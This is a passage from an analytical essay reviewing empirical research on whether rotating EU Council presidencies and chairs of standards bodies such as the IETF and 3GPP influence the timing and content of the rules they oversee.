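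- **Whether the argument reaches beyond the Council.** Much of what restrains a presidency comes from rotation, the Commission's draft and the permanent staff. The chair of a standards committee can stay for years and has an employer with a stake in the result. The Commission may ask for a standard, but the committee writes the first draft.

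## Does control of the timetable change the result?

A chair's control of the timetable can change a law only if meeting time follows the chair's wishes, extra meeting time speeds bills up, and passing a bill earlier or later changes its content. Researchers have good data on meeting time, conflicting results on speed, and very little evidence on whether timing changes content.

### Who gets the meeting rooms

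Häge studied working parties from 1995 to 2014. He obtained the Council's meeting records, almost 79,000 entries, through access-to-documents requests, then picked out the working parties and sorted them into 17 policy fields. For each month he calculated each field's share of all working-party time. He removed the long-term trend and split the remaining variation into differences between presidencies, seasonal differences between months, and everything else.

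Differences between presidencies accounted for 37% of the variation in the share of meeting time given to research policy and 29% for telecommunications, whose working party later negotiated the EU AI Act. They accounted for more than 10% in most other fields. A typical presidency gave research a share about 31% above or below the average. If a field normally gets 4% of meeting time, a swing of that size takes it to 5.2% or 2.8%. Environment was the exception, with no difference between presidencies. A single working party handles nearly all EU environmental bills and by convention meets every week, so the chair has little room to add or remove meetings.

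Häge did not measure the presidencies' priorities, because their programmes differ too much in length and style for word counts to be comparable. He called his design a "hoop test". If meeting time had not varied between presidencies, he could have rejected the idea of scheduling power. He did find variation, but this does not prove that the chairs caused it.

One weakness is that a large bill can keep a working party busy for 18 months. That raises the working party's share under three presidencies in a row, which looks like a difference between presidencies even if none of the three chairs cared about the bill. Häge points out that many outside pressures last much longer or much shorter than six months, and his conclusion held whether the trend he removed fitted the data closely or loosely. But even his closest-fitting trend averages over about four years, which would leave much of an 18-month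 rise. Repeating the calculation with false half-years, such as April to September, would show how much of the variation starts and stops with the chair.

Bills also need more meetings at some stages than at others. Häge answers that the presidency allots the rooms itself and can always delay or add a meeting, so the state of a bill can only weaken or strengthen the effect of the chair's priorities. This shows that chairs could override the state of a bill, but not that they did. Better evidence comes from a study by Warntjen, described by Häge, that followed a group of disputed bills on health and safety at work through 12 presidencies. Presidencies that made the subject a priority scheduled more meetings on it. The stage of the bills is unlikely to explain this, because the bills only got older while the chairs' interest rose and fell.

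Control of meetings gave chairs less influence at summits than in the Council. In a study summarised by the Comparative Agendas Project, Petya Alexandrova and Arco Timmermans compared EU summit conclusions with governments' annual policy speeches in five member states, for the years when the rotating presidency still prepared the summits. Häge reports that holding the presidency made no overall difference to the summit agenda, and suggests that summits have less room on their agendas than the Council does.

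### Whose priorities are they?

A chair might also follow its own programme and still have little influence, if the programme only copied the Commission's plans. To test where the priorities come from, Vaznonytė (2020), in *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, hand-coded the programmes of the presidencies from 1997 to 2017 and measured how much attention each gave to each policy field. The best explanation for the differences was how much the governing parties at home cared about the subject.

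Her doctoral thesis, *Many Policies, Little Time* (Vaznonytė, 2018), adds two others. Eastern member states set different priorities from the rest, and every country's programme tended to follow the conclusions of the European Council. So the programmes partly reflect national priorities and partly what the heads of government have asked for. This does not fully answer the objection, because she measured the outside influence of the summits, not of the Commission's own work programme.

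The summits also complicate any study of speed. Bressanelli, Koop and colleagues (2025) collected data on EU laws from 1999 to 2024 and found that national leaders regularly name particular bills in their conclusions to try to speed them up or unblock them. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (2026, *In the shadow of the European Council*) argue that the leaders' political authority does make the procedure faster. A bill that moves quickly under one presidency may therefore be moving on the leaders' instructions.

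### From attention to finished laws

Using evidence from environmental policy between 1984 and 2001, Warntjen (2007) reported in *Steering the Union* that presidencies steer law-making towards their national priorities. His thesis sets out the analysis, in which he calculated for each of 35 presidencies the share of pending environmental proposals that the Council dealt with at first reading, which averaged 23%. He measured each government's interest in the environment from its parties' election manifestos.

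Across all 35 presidencies, a government's interest was unrelated to the share of proposals it dealt with. The correlation was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. France in 1984 had the least interested government in the sample and dealt with 8 of 17 proposals, the highest rate of all. Germany in 1994 had the most interested government and dealt with 3 of 28. When Warntjen left out those two, the correlation rose to 0.30. When he also left out Sweden in 2001, whose manifestos did not reflect its presidency's green programme, it reached 0.37, which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

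After adding controls, he estimated that each standard deviation of extra interest led a presidency to deal with 15.7% more proposals, or about one more for a presidency that would otherwise have dealt with six. Even that may be too high, because the 15.7% applies to smaller countries without a strong environmental record. For a large country, the same coefficients give an increase of about 6%.

The effect Warntjen found is fragile because it appears only after the worst-fitting cases, France and Germany, are removed. He followed standard statistical advice on outliers, but these were real presidencies, and the chair's level of interest didn't hold back France or help Germany. He was also surprised to find that the Council dealt with fewer environmental proposals when its members as a whole cared more about the environment, which casts some doubt on the manifesto measure.

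His result is also in some tension with Häge's, because environment is the only field where Häge found no difference in meeting time between presidencies. Both could be right if green chairs used the same weekly meetings for different bills, or pushed harder among ambassadors and ministers, though neither study shows that they did.

In her thesis, Vaznonytė looked for a similar link in a wider range of laws and mostly found none. She used software to sort 6,316 legal acts from 20 years into 16 topics by vocabulary, and counted the acts the EU adopted on each topic in each half-year. Sudden jumps in these counts coincided with institutional changes, such as new treaties and enlargements, but not with changes in the presidencies' emphasis. She checked the presidencies' role in only two fields, fisheries and food safety.

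She also identified 46 laws that the EU proposed and adopted within a single presidency under co-decision, which requires Parliament and Council to agree. Only 34% matched what the presidency had promised in its programme. Another 26% were in a field the programme had stressed but dealt with a different issue, and 40% had no connection to the programme. Laws rarely pass this quickly, and some of these responded to emergencies such as the euro crisis, so they are a poor guide to how chairs treat ordinary bills.

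*Can we do what we say we will do?* (Cross and Vaznonytė, 2020) examines how presidencies' stated goals affect the efficiency of EU decision-making, taking into account how effective the presiding government is. This is sensible because a government can announce priorities that its administration is too weak to pursue.

### Bills that the chair left alone

A chair needs other governments' help to speed a bill up, but it can slow one down by doing nothing. In her thesis, Vaznonytė looked for such delays under the 15 presidencies from 2010 to mid-2017, after the Lisbon Treaty. She selected laws that a country eventually voted against, that were pending during that country's presidency, and that the Council did not discuss in that half-year. To check that the chair was not simply overloaded, she paired each with a law in the same field that the same presidency finished.

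She found a delay in four of the 15 presidencies.

| Presidency | What it delayed | When the law passed |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2010 | Road charges for lorries | September 2011 |
| Poland, 2011 | Entry rules for seasonal workers from outside the EU | February 2014 |
| Latvia, 2015 | Pay and conditions of workers posted to another EU country | June 2018 |
| Luxembourg, 2015 | Rules for money market funds | June 2017 |

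Luxembourg is the clearest case. It has a large fund industry, and the Commission's 2013 proposal threatened part of it. In October 2015 the Commission offered to help the presidency move the bill forward, and Luxembourg promised to look for consensus. A Luxembourg official told Vaznonytė that the government had decided to leave the bill alone during its six months in the chair, partly to look neutral. But she found no recorded Council discussion of the bill before mid-2016, so there was none under Greece, Italy or Latvia, the three previous chairs, either.

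The Latvian case is weaker because there was no bill yet. Latvia and eight other eastern governments objected to the Commission's plan to revise the rules on posted workers, and the proposal came out in 2016, after Latvia's term. Vaznonytė suggests that the Commission may have waited to please the Latvian chair, but she also notes that the migration crisis was taking up the Commission's attention, and she leaves the question open.

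Neither country seems to have gained much in the text. Luxembourg cast the only vote against the fund rules, and a Latvian diplomat said that the final law ignored Latvia's demands. These cases don't rule out that delay can work, because Vaznonytė's method starts from votes against the final law. It therefore tends to find chairs who delayed a bill and still disliked the result. It will miss a chair who delayed a bill, got a better text and voted for it, the kind of case that would show timing changing content.

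In Tallberg's best-known example, Germany held back an almost finished directive on recycling old cars during its 1999 presidency. Warntjen objected that Tallberg relied on press reports and did not systematically measure the other governments' positions. Without those measurements, it is hard to tell how much the chair affected the outcome.

### How timing could become content

A bill doesn't expire when the presidency changes, so one chair cannot kill it by waiting. It dies if the Commission withdraws it, as it did with a 2012 proposal on the right to strike that had too little support. For delay alone to lead to withdrawal, several presidencies in a row would have to ignore the bill. None of these studies observed this, and Vaznonytė could not have, because her sample includes only laws that reached a vote.

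A legal deadline makes delay much more powerful. The AI Omnibus had to pass before August 2026, when the duties it postponed were due to start, so a chair who opposed the postponement could have won by delaying it until then. This is an inference from the rules, not from an observed case. Luxembourg's delay could have provided more time under the old rules. A six-month delay to a rule that will last ten years removes about 5% of its life, which may benefit the industry concerned even if the text never changes.

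A chair could plausibly also do the opposite and close a bill before its opponents have organised, because governments need time to find allies. But the quick laws that Vaznonytė examined closely don't seem to have passed this way. Under Latvia's chairmanship, the EU agreed between February and May 2015 to pay out money for youth employment schemes earlier, and no government voted against or abstained. Luxembourg completed a directive on sharing companies' tax rulings nine months after the Commission proposed it, and every government could have vetoed it.

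If chairs were rushing bills past their opponents, quick laws should attract more votes against, or more complaints afterwards, than slow ones on similar subjects. None of these studies tested that prediction, so it too is an inference. The people most likely to be surprised by a rushed bill are probably outside the Council, such as small firms and campaigners, because governments have an official in the working party from the start.

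There is some evidence that proposals are held back for a friendlier chair, though it mainly concerns the Commission. Van Gruisen and Crombez (2021), in *How the Commission uses the Council Presidency to maintain its influence*, modelled a Commission that can publish a proposal now or wait for the next presidency. They then compared the positions that experts attributed to the Commission and each government at the start of negotiations. Under co-decision, the country in the chair was much closer to the Commission than other countries were. This was not the case under the consultation procedure, where the Commission has less need of a friendly chair because the Parliament has no veto and the Council can amend the Commission's text only by unanimity.

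Van Gruisen and Crombez found this pattern in positions, but did not observe the Commission holding back a draft. Governments may also move closer to the Commission because they are about to take the chair, as Allerkamp's work on shifting positions suggests. But that does not easily explain the difference between the two procedures, since a government wanting to look constructive would presumably do so under both.

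It is less clear whether chairs delay bills for a like-minded successor. Luxembourg, at least, did not benefit from its successors. The governments agreed a position on money market funds within about six months after it left the chair, and Luxembourg opposed the final law.

### Is six months long enough?

EU laws usually take much longer than one presidency. *The Trio Presidency and the Efficiency of Council Decision-Making* (van Gruisen, 2019) covers 1,927 proposals from 2000 to 2012 and finds that the Council took about 15 months on average to reach a first agreement, long enough to span three or four presidencies. A few very slow bills pull the average up, so the typical one is quicker. The time to agreement rose from 145 days in 1976 to 430 in 2006, according to earlier figures by Häge that van Gruisen cites.

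The other studies fit this. In Warntjen's sample, the average presidency left about three quarters of the pending environmental proposals to its successor. Vaznonytė's data include 46 laws that began and ended in one term, little more than one for each presidency over 20 years.

Handovers may delay bills, because a new chair with different priorities may not build on its predecessor's progress. Van Gruisen tested this using the trios' 18-month programmes, which have been compulsory since January 2007. He compared the average time to agreement for bills proposed before and after that date. Later bills reached agreement significantly faster, and disagreement between governments delayed them less.

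Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in the same month, but van Gruisen argues that two extra members would have slowed the Council down, so the true effect may be larger. Germany also took over the chair that month, though a German effect should have faded when its term ended. The more serious doubt is that when he used a simpler regression method, the estimate was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

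In six months, a presidency can rarely take a disputed bill from proposal to agreement, but it can finish one that is nearly ready or leave it to a successor. Its influence over timing depends heavily on what its predecessors hand over. Denmark had only a few weeks with the Data Omnibus after the Commission published it, so it could hardly have settled anything. Ireland received the bill after seven months of work and reached a common position in less than four months.

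## Do EU laws land nearer the position of the country in the chair?

A presidency can speed up a bill without changing its wording. If chairs do shape the wording, then over many laws the final texts should be closer to the chair's position than they would have been under a different chair. Checking this requires a record of what every government wanted, which the Council does not publish. Governments rarely vote against a text in public, even if they objected to it in the working party, and official documents contain more about procedure than about governments' positions. Political scientists therefore interviewed people who had taken part in the talks. *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2025) reviews five such data sets. Most of the statistical evidence on whether chairs shape ordinary EU laws comes from the largest.

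### Laws on a scale from 0 to 100

That data set is Decision-Making in the European Union, or DEU. Researchers break each proposed law into the few issues that governments disagreed about. For each issue they ask an expert, usually a diplomat or official who followed the talks, to name the most extreme positions anyone took, which become 0 and 100. The expert then places the other governments, the Commission and the Parliament between them, according to how far apart they were politically, and has to justify the placements. The final law gets a place on the same scale. The expert also scores how much each government cared about the issue, on a second scale where 50 means that a government would argue its case but not use its power.

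The first release covers 66 proposals that were pending around 1999 and 2000, when the EU had 15 members, and that caused some controversy.

The numbers are meaningful only within their own issue. In the talks on Socrates, an EU education programme, one issue ran from no money at 0 to €2.5 billion at 100, and another ran from the phrase "European Dimension of Education" to "European Education Area". A 30-point gain on the first is a lot of money, but it is hard to picture what the same gain on the second would mean. Warntjen compares averaging such gains to averaging a multinational's profits in several currencies without converting them.

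A dispute from 2012 shows how to calculate a chair's gain. Governments disagreed about how fast to adopt a law making the European Central Bank the supervisor of eurozone banks. *Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone*, by Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues, used data modelled on DEU, with no firm deadline scored as 0, adoption by the end of 2013 as 50 and adoption by the end of 2012 as 100. Eight governments, including Germany's, were at one end of the scale, and ten, including those of France and Cyprus, were at the other. They settled on 50 in the second half of 2012, while Cyprus held the presidency.

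Cyprus ended up 50 points from what it wanted. Whether it did well depends on what would have happened under a different chair. If the governments had settled on the unweighted average of their 18 positions, about 56, Cyprus would have been 44 points from its goal, so it did about 6 points worse than that. But the law needed unanimity, and any government that wanted no deadline could have held out for none. If they had all done so, the result would have been 0, and Cyprus did 50 points better than that. Neither comparison shows that Cyprus caused the difference, since nine other governments wanted the same thing.

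### Two studies of the same laws

*The council presidency in the European Union* (Thomson 2008) uses the first release of DEU to measure how far each government's position was from the outcome. Governments with extreme positions usually end up further from the outcome, whether or not they are in the chair. The paper therefore controls for how far each position was from everybody else's, weighting the others by their votes and how much they cared. It also controls for the average extremity of all the positions, the government's own voting power, the legislative procedure and the voting threshold.

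Outcomes were closer to the position of the country that held the presidency when the law was adopted. The result is significant at the 10% level, a lenient standard. If chairs had no influence, chance would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. In some cases, whether chairing earlier in the talks helped a country depended on the voting threshold and on its position relative to the others.

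Warntjen reanalysed the same data because he distrusted comparisons of distance across issues. He dropped issues with missing information and acts that were not generally binding, which left 94 issues and 1,381 observations, each pairing one government with one issue. For each pair, he recorded whether the law landed closer to the government than a model of bargaining without a chair would predict. This yes-or-no measure avoids comparing distances across issues, but it treats a gain of one point the same as a gain of sixty. His results therefore show how often chairs beat the prediction, not how far they move a law.

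He used two models because there is no agreement on how the Council bargains. The pivot model represents hard bargaining, in which the government whose vote is decisive, and which is closest to the reversion point, holds out for exactly what it wants. In the seven-member example, where five votes pass a rule and the reversion point is 0, that government is the member at 40, so the model predicts 40.

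The compromise model represents give and take. It predicts an average of all positions, weighted by voting power and by how much each government cares:

outcome = sum of (salience × power × position) ÷ sum of (salience × power)

With seven equal members who care equally, the compromise model gives 50. If the member at 90 cares twice as much as the others, it gives 55. Suppose the seven care equally and settle on 45, with the member at 90 in the chair. The outcome is five points closer to the chair's position than the pivot model's prediction of 40, but five points further from it than the compromise model's prediction of 50. An advantage that shows up against both models is therefore more convincing than one that shows up against only one.

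Warntjen also tried to separate power from luck, since a government may get its way because the Parliament or the Commission wanted the same thing. He counted either institution as a supporter if it and the government were on the same side of the midpoint between the reversion point and the outcome, meaning that both preferred the new law to the old one or both did not. He then controlled for this support, each country's general success, the voting threshold, the procedure, the type of law and how much the government cared.

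Signing the law was the only stage at which the chair reliably gained. These are the estimated chances that a law lands closer to a government than the model predicts:

| Model of bargaining | Commission supports the government | Not in the chair at signing | In the chair at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | No | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Pivot | Yes | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Compromise | No | 28.2% | 43.7% |
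| Compromise | Yes | 49.9% | 66.3% |

The chair's advantage is about 16 percentage points in three of the rows and 23 in the other. It is significant at the 1% level against the pivot model and, with controls, at the 5% level against the compromise model. The Commission's support gave governments outside the chair a similar advantage, 18 points against the pivot model and 22 against the compromise model. Warntjen found no significant difference in the chair's advantage when it cared about the law, when the law needed only a qualified majority, or when the Commission supported its position.

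A third team, whose study Warntjen describes, measured chairs against a weighted average of all positions and also found a gain only at adoption. But all three studies used the same 66 proposals, so they are closer to one finding reached by three methods than to three separate findings.

### Why the last chair would gain

In the deadline model from earlier, a chair does best when members cannot wait for the next chair. The final stage of lawmaking comes closest to this. Under co-decision, the first reading has no time limit, but the later readings do, and a bill falls if Parliament and Council have not agreed by the end of the third. A chair who takes a bill through that last reading can credibly tell the others that they will get no better offer. The model therefore predicts roughly what Warntjen found: no gain at first reading and a gain at the end.

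He thinks the chair's advantage comes mainly from time pressure and from knowing more than the others. If it came from the chair's right to draft compromises, it should have appeared at first reading too, because the chair also drafts then. But he concedes that a chair might influence when laws pass and not their content.

His own figures allow a rough test. He ran the analysis separately for co-decision and for consultation, under which the Parliament only gives an opinion and there is no deadline at any stage. The table gives his coefficients, in which 0 means the chair has no advantage and 1 means its odds of beating the prediction are 2.7 times as high. The bottom row adds the first two rows to show the combined effect for a country that chaired both stages.

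| Stage chaired | Consultation, pivot model | Consultation, compromise model | Co-decision, pivot model | Co-decision, compromise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political agreement at first reading | −1.18 | −1.11 | −0.11 | 0.18 |
| Signing | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Under the consultation procedure, a country that brokered the political agreement and also signed the law gained almost nothing. The countries that did well had signed a text that governments agreed under an earlier presidency. They had little chance to rewrite it, although Germany held back the directive on old cars at that stage in 1999. A simpler explanation for their success is that a country that inherits a finished text signs it if it likes it and otherwise works on something else.

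Under co-decision, the advantage remains for a country that chaired both stages. Co-decision has deadlines and late bargaining with the Parliament, and it is the procedure for most EU laws today, including the EU AI Act. These calculations are rough, since the first-reading figures have wide margins of error and only 39 observations involve a country that chaired both stages. But they fit the deadline model better than the idea that every chair has a steady influence on the text.

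They also give reason to doubt that results from 1999 still apply. Most trilogues now take place during the first reading, which has no legal deadline. If deadline pressure gave the last chair its advantage, that advantage should now be smaller on ordinary bills but should survive on bills with their own deadline, such as the AI Omnibus.

### After enlargement and after Lisbon

The EU had 15 members when governments negotiated these laws. It admitted ten more in 2004, and the Lisbon Treaty changed the presidency's role in 2009.

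The finding seems to hold for the years around the 2004 enlargement. Thomson's 2011 book covers more than 300 issues, and Häge lists it among the studies that find an advantage for the chair at adoption. Häge also includes a 2009 article by Javier Arregui and Thomson in that group, but Lundgren and colleagues cite it as evidence that holding the presidency makes no difference, so the article shouldn't count heavily for either side.

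Lundgren and four colleagues, including Tallberg, ran the main test for the period after Lisbon and found no effect of holding the presidency. They studied 39 disputed issues in the eurozone reforms of 2010 to 2015, such as the rescue funds, the tighter budget rules and the banking union. They scored each government's success as 100 minus the distance between its position and the outcome, so 100 means that it got exactly what it asked for. The average was 61. A country that held the presidency when the governments decided an issue scored 0.27 points higher than one that did not, other things being equal.

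But the standard error on that estimate is 6.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 13-point loss to a 13-point gain. Thirteen points would be a big advantage, about a third of the 38 points a government gained by sharing the Commission's position. When Lundgren and colleagues changed the specification, the estimate ranged from −2.6 to 0.3 points and was just as imprecise. The chair may still have had some influence, but if so it was too small or too irregular to detect in 39 issues.

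The setting is also a problem, because some of these reforms were treaties between governments or rescue programmes for Greece, and heads of government took many of the main decisions. The country holding the presidency has not chaired their summits since 2009, so for part of the sample the variable counts a country as chair when it was not. That would push the estimate towards zero even if the chair has influence in ordinary working parties.

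It is unclear whether the effect has shrunk. Nobody has measured it before and after Lisbon on comparable laws with the same method, and there is little data for doing so. According to Bicchi and Arregui, the third release of DEU covers 141 proposals and 363 issues from 1999 to 2019, drawn from 494 interviews. Only 16 of the proposals date from 2016 to 2019. At the average number of issues per proposal, they would give about 41 issues on which to observe a chair's influence, hardly more than Lundgren and colleagues had.

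There are reasons to expect a smaller effect now. The chair has 26 other governments to satisfy, up from 14, and Vaznonytė says the treaty substantially weakened the office. But trilogues still give the chair an information advantage.

The fourth release, *DEU IV*, covers 113 issues from 2019 to 2024, the years in which the EU negotiated the AI Act. It maps the party groups in the Parliament but treats the Council as a single actor, so it cannot show whether any of those laws landed nearer the position of the country in the chair.

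### How the numbers could mislead

The most damaging objection, which Häge raises against all the studies based on DEU, is that chairs may finish the files they like and shelve the rest.

Suppose that chairs have no influence on the content of laws. A country faces ten files, and the likely result is 10 points from its position on five of them and 50 points on the other five, an average of 30. While in the chair, it finishes four of the near files and one of the far ones, so the laws it signs are an average of 18 points from its position. Comparing the two averages would show a 12-point advantage for the chair, all of it due to the choice of files.

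Thomson's control for extreme positions removes some of this. Warntjen's method is better protected than Häge's criticism implies. A government 10 points from the predicted outcome ends up closer than predicted only if the law lands less than 20 points from the prediction in that government's direction. For a government 50 points away, the limit is 100 points. Governments near the prediction are therefore less likely to end up closer than predicted, so a chair that finished only the files on which it was a moderate would lower its score.

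His method does not account for a chair that watches the deal take shape before deciding whether to finish it. Such a chair can sign if the Parliament happens to move the text toward the chair's position, and let meeting time run out if the text moves away. The method would then count every law the chair signs as a success, even though the chair has not changed a word. The consultation figures look roughly like what this would produce.

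Häge points out that the experts interviewed may not have separated what a government wanted from what it argued for as chair. Suppose the model predicts an outcome of 50, the governments are heading for 60, and the chair privately wants 30 but backs 60 to get a deal. If the expert records the chair's position as 30, the outcome is ten points further from that position than the model predicted, which counts as a loss for the chair. If the expert records 60, the chair seems to have got exactly what it wanted, even though it made a concession.

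This is a concern because, according to Allerkamp, governments in the minority change their stance when they take the chair. Experts who already know the outcome may also remember governments' positions as closer to it than they were. That alone would not favour the chair, since it affects all governments alike. Bicchi and Arregui report that researchers check the interviews against documents and other interviewees, but cannot put a margin of error on an expert's answer.

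One of Warntjen's results is evidence against a general bias of this kind. A country that chaired while a bill was merely pending did no better than a country that never chaired it. If experts flattered presidencies as such, or if countries did better because they sent stronger teams to Brussels for their term, countries that chaired while a bill was pending should also have gained something. The second possibility is worth checking because the quality of a country's staff in Brussels does seem to matter. *Do member states' permanent representations matter for their bargaining success? (2021)* found that an effective permanent representation, the national office that negotiates in the Council, can partly shape the outcome under certain conditions.

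Warntjen's estimate of the chair's advantage rests on at most 94 of the sample's 1,381 observations, because each issue has only one country in the chair at signing. Several of those 94 belong to the same law, and they come from at most seven presidencies. All the laws were pending in 1999 or 2000. None can still have been pending when Denmark took over in July 2002, because Warntjen notes that Denmark never chaired any of them at any stage. The country in the chair at signing can therefore only have been Germany, Finland, Portugal, France, Sweden, Belgium or Spain, each for one term.

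Controlling for each country's general success can show whether Sweden did better as the last chair than it usually does, but not whether this was because it was in the chair or because the first half of 2001 happened to suit it. Adding more years of data helps only slowly, because even the twenty years in the third release give almost every country only one or two presidencies.

### What the rotation settles

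The fixed order of presidencies removes one large difficulty in measuring the chair's influence. In many committees, members choose a chair who is already influential or whose views are close to their own, which makes it hard to separate the influence of the person from that of the post. EU governments set the order years ahead, so Sweden's turn in 2001 did not depend on how persuasive it was or whether others liked its views on the bills then pending.

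But the order fixes only which country presides in which half-year. The chair has some influence over which laws reach their final stage in that half-year, and so does the Commission if it times its proposals for a friendly presidency, as van Gruisen and Crombez argue.

A better test would check whether each law leans towards the country that was due to preside at a date set in advance, say 18 months after the Commission's proposal, regardless of which country signed it. A chair could not improve its score by dropping files, because the dropped files would still count against it. The estimate would be weaker, since many laws finish earlier or later than the chosen date, but its meaning would be clear. None of the studies of DEU described here does this.

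The budget comes close to such a test. The EU has to agree a budget every year, so a presidency that dislikes how the talks are going cannot leave them to a friendlier successor. This gives more weight to Aksoy's finding, cited by Häge, that countries in the chair during budget talks get more money. Häge also cites Carnegie and Marinov, who found that countries use their term to steer more development aid to their former colonies. They treated the rotation as a natural experiment, since nobody set the order of presidencies to benefit former colonies.

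These results are the best evidence that the chair itself brings a gain, because the choice of files can't easily explain them. They also fit the deadline model, since budget talks run to a fixed calendar. It is less certain that the gain carries over to the wording of laws. Governments can give a chair extra money without changing anything else, but a clause in a regulation binds all of them for years, so they have more reason to fight over it.

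## Do chairs of standards committees and codes shape the text?

Standards committees don't rotate their chairs on a fixed schedule as the Council does, so a chair's influence is harder to isolate. Members usually choose someone experienced and well connected, whose employer may be the kind of firm that would get its way even without the chair. Researchers have learned much more about who becomes chair than about what chairs do in the role.

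### What a standards chair can do

The chair of a standards committee usually leaves the writing to others and influences the wording through the way the committee works, whereas a Council presidency rewrites the text itself.

The chair's most important power is judging consensus. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, avoids formal votes. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which participants often show by humming, and the chairs decide when a group has reached it, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026). The IETF has no formal definition of the term, according to *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010), a study of the organisation published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012. People usually take it to mean the group's dominant view, supported by well over 51% of active participants.

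This vagueness would matter a lot in the seven-member example, where a chair at 90 gets anything from 20 to 90 depending on how many members have to agree. A chair who could decide what counts as consensus could choose the result. An IETF chair has less freedom because the group gets a last call for comments after the chair declares a consensus. A steering group then reviews the draft, asks the whole IETF for comments, and hears appeals.

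Chairs also decide the order of discussion. 3GPP receives more written proposals than its meetings can discuss, and the chair of each group chooses which to take first. RCR Wireless' *Linking 3GPP activities to influence and patents* describes chairs who gave priority to proposals backed by several companies, which forced participants to work together. Although such a rule applies equally to every firm, it helps those that already have allies.

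In the IETF the chairs also choose the editors, who turn the group's decisions into wording. Editors probably have some of the proposal power that the Council presidency has, since most participants will not argue over every sentence. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025), a study of the web's standards body, accepts that editing and chairing may have a significant effect on standards, but it instead measures how many representatives each organisation sends.

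Finally, a chair can close a debate or let it run. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005), a study of 3GPP, explains why the timing matters there. A group develops a new feature until the draft is at least 80% complete and the parent group approves it. After that, anyone who wants different wording has to submit a formal change request, while a firm whose idea is already in the draft only has to defend it.

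Leiponen thinks members choose chairs partly for their fairness, which rules out blatant favouritism. But she argues that chairs can still subtly steer the work towards a result that suits their own company.

### A neutral chair on a company salary

Most of these chairs have a duty of neutrality to the committee but are paid by an employer with a stake in the standard. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, point out that the employer gives up a senior expert's time, and that firms are more willing to do this the more they stand to gain from the standard. They describe getting employees into these posts as one of companies' most salient strategies for gaining influence.

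The best-documented abuse involves the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel, a small rival, sold a version that worked after a short delay. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chair of the subcommittee that interpreted the code. He and the subcommittee's chair helped to draft a letter asking the society whether the code allowed such a delay. The society passed the letter to the chair, who wrote a reply suggesting that the rival device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

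The two men damaged a competitor by changing what customers thought the code meant, without changing its text. The facts came out only through years of litigation, which shows how hard it is to prove an abuse.

Other accusations have been harder to prove. TruePosition, which made technology for locating mobile phones, sued Ericsson and others in 2011, alleging that rivals' employees had used their chairs at 3GPP to keep its method out of a standard. According to Baron and Kanevskaia, the standards bodies' governing bodies found no breach of procedure in the chair's decisions. The IETF's appeal bodies have likewise found no conflict of interest when participants challenged chairs over their employers. These organisations were judging their own officials, so their findings are weak evidence that the chairs were neutral, though losing firms also have reason to blame the chair.

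### Who gets the post

Baron and Kanevskaia asked whether people become chairs because of who they are or whom they work for. They collected 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP (1999 to 2019) and the IETF (1994 to 2019). The records cover 43,209 people, of whom 1,286 had chaired a group. Their research centre receives money from Qualcomm and Intel, two of the firms in the data. The table compares chairs with everyone who attended from 2014 to 2017.

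| | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work for one of the 5 most active firms | 25% | 45% | 15% | 32% |
| Work for one of the 20 most active firms | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |
| Earlier meetings attended, on average | 57 | 113 | 11 | 33 |
| Live in China | 19% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| Live in Europe | 34% | 59% | 25% | 30% |

Employees of the five most active firms (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm) hold far more than a proportionate share of chairs, but they also have more experience and more patents than other participants. To test whether experience and patents explain the difference, Baron and Kanevskaia compared the person who filled each of 110 vacancies at 3GPP and 585 at the IETF with the people who had attended in the year before. Once they took experience and patents into account, the advantage of working for one of the five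 firms was no longer significant at 3GPP, but part of it remained at the IETF.

Baron and Kanevskaia then followed people who changed employer. If the same engineer becomes more likely to get a chair after moving to Cisco, the employer probably matters, unless Cisco hired the engineer because a chairmanship was coming. They therefore also looked at mergers and takeovers, in which an engineer gets a new employer without changing jobs. At the IETF, joining one of the five firms in this way raised the chance of becoming a chair, though only at the lenient 10% significance level. At 3GPP it had no significant effect.

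This is the opposite of what one would expect, because 3GPP admits people only as representatives of a member company, while anybody can take part in the IETF as an individual. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that the difference comes from 3GPP's rules, which aim for a balance of interests. For instance, a group's chair and vice-chair normally cannot come from the same region or the same group of companies. The IETF relies on openness and has no such rule.

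Baron and Kanevskaia find these results fairly reassuring. Chairs who owe their post to their own standing keep that standing if they change employers, and they risk their reputation if they favour the current one. But a firm usually paid for the meetings where these chairs gained their experience, which weakens the argument. Over four years, 3GPP chairs are also named on an average of 0.64 recent inventions that firms have declared essential to a standard, against 0.19 for the average attendee. Engineers with that record know the subject well and have a personal reason to favour a particular outcome.

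The study covers chairs only up to their appointment. Baron and Kanevskaia write that stronger conclusions would require evidence on how chairs behave once they have the post.

### Does the post change the standard?

Leiponen studied whether firms in 3GPP benefited from meeting each other outside it, in the many industry associations that promote a particular technology. Her sample was 122 firms, about half of those in 3GPP. For 2001 and 2002, she recorded how many chairs and vice-chairs each firm had, and what share of its change requests 3GPP approved.

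Belonging to associations seems to have helped firms gain influence in 3GPP. Firms held about 25% more chair and vice-chair posts for each extra association they belonged to in 2000, other things being equal. Firms that belonged to more associations also got a larger share of their change requests approved. They could use the associations to win support for a proposal before it reached 3GPP.

This does not show that chairs help their employers. Leiponen treats the posts and the approved requests as two signs of influence and explains both by the firm's connections. She does not test whether holding a post leads to more approvals, and she warns that data from a single period cannot establish causes. A firm with many allies might win its change requests just as often without holding any chairs.

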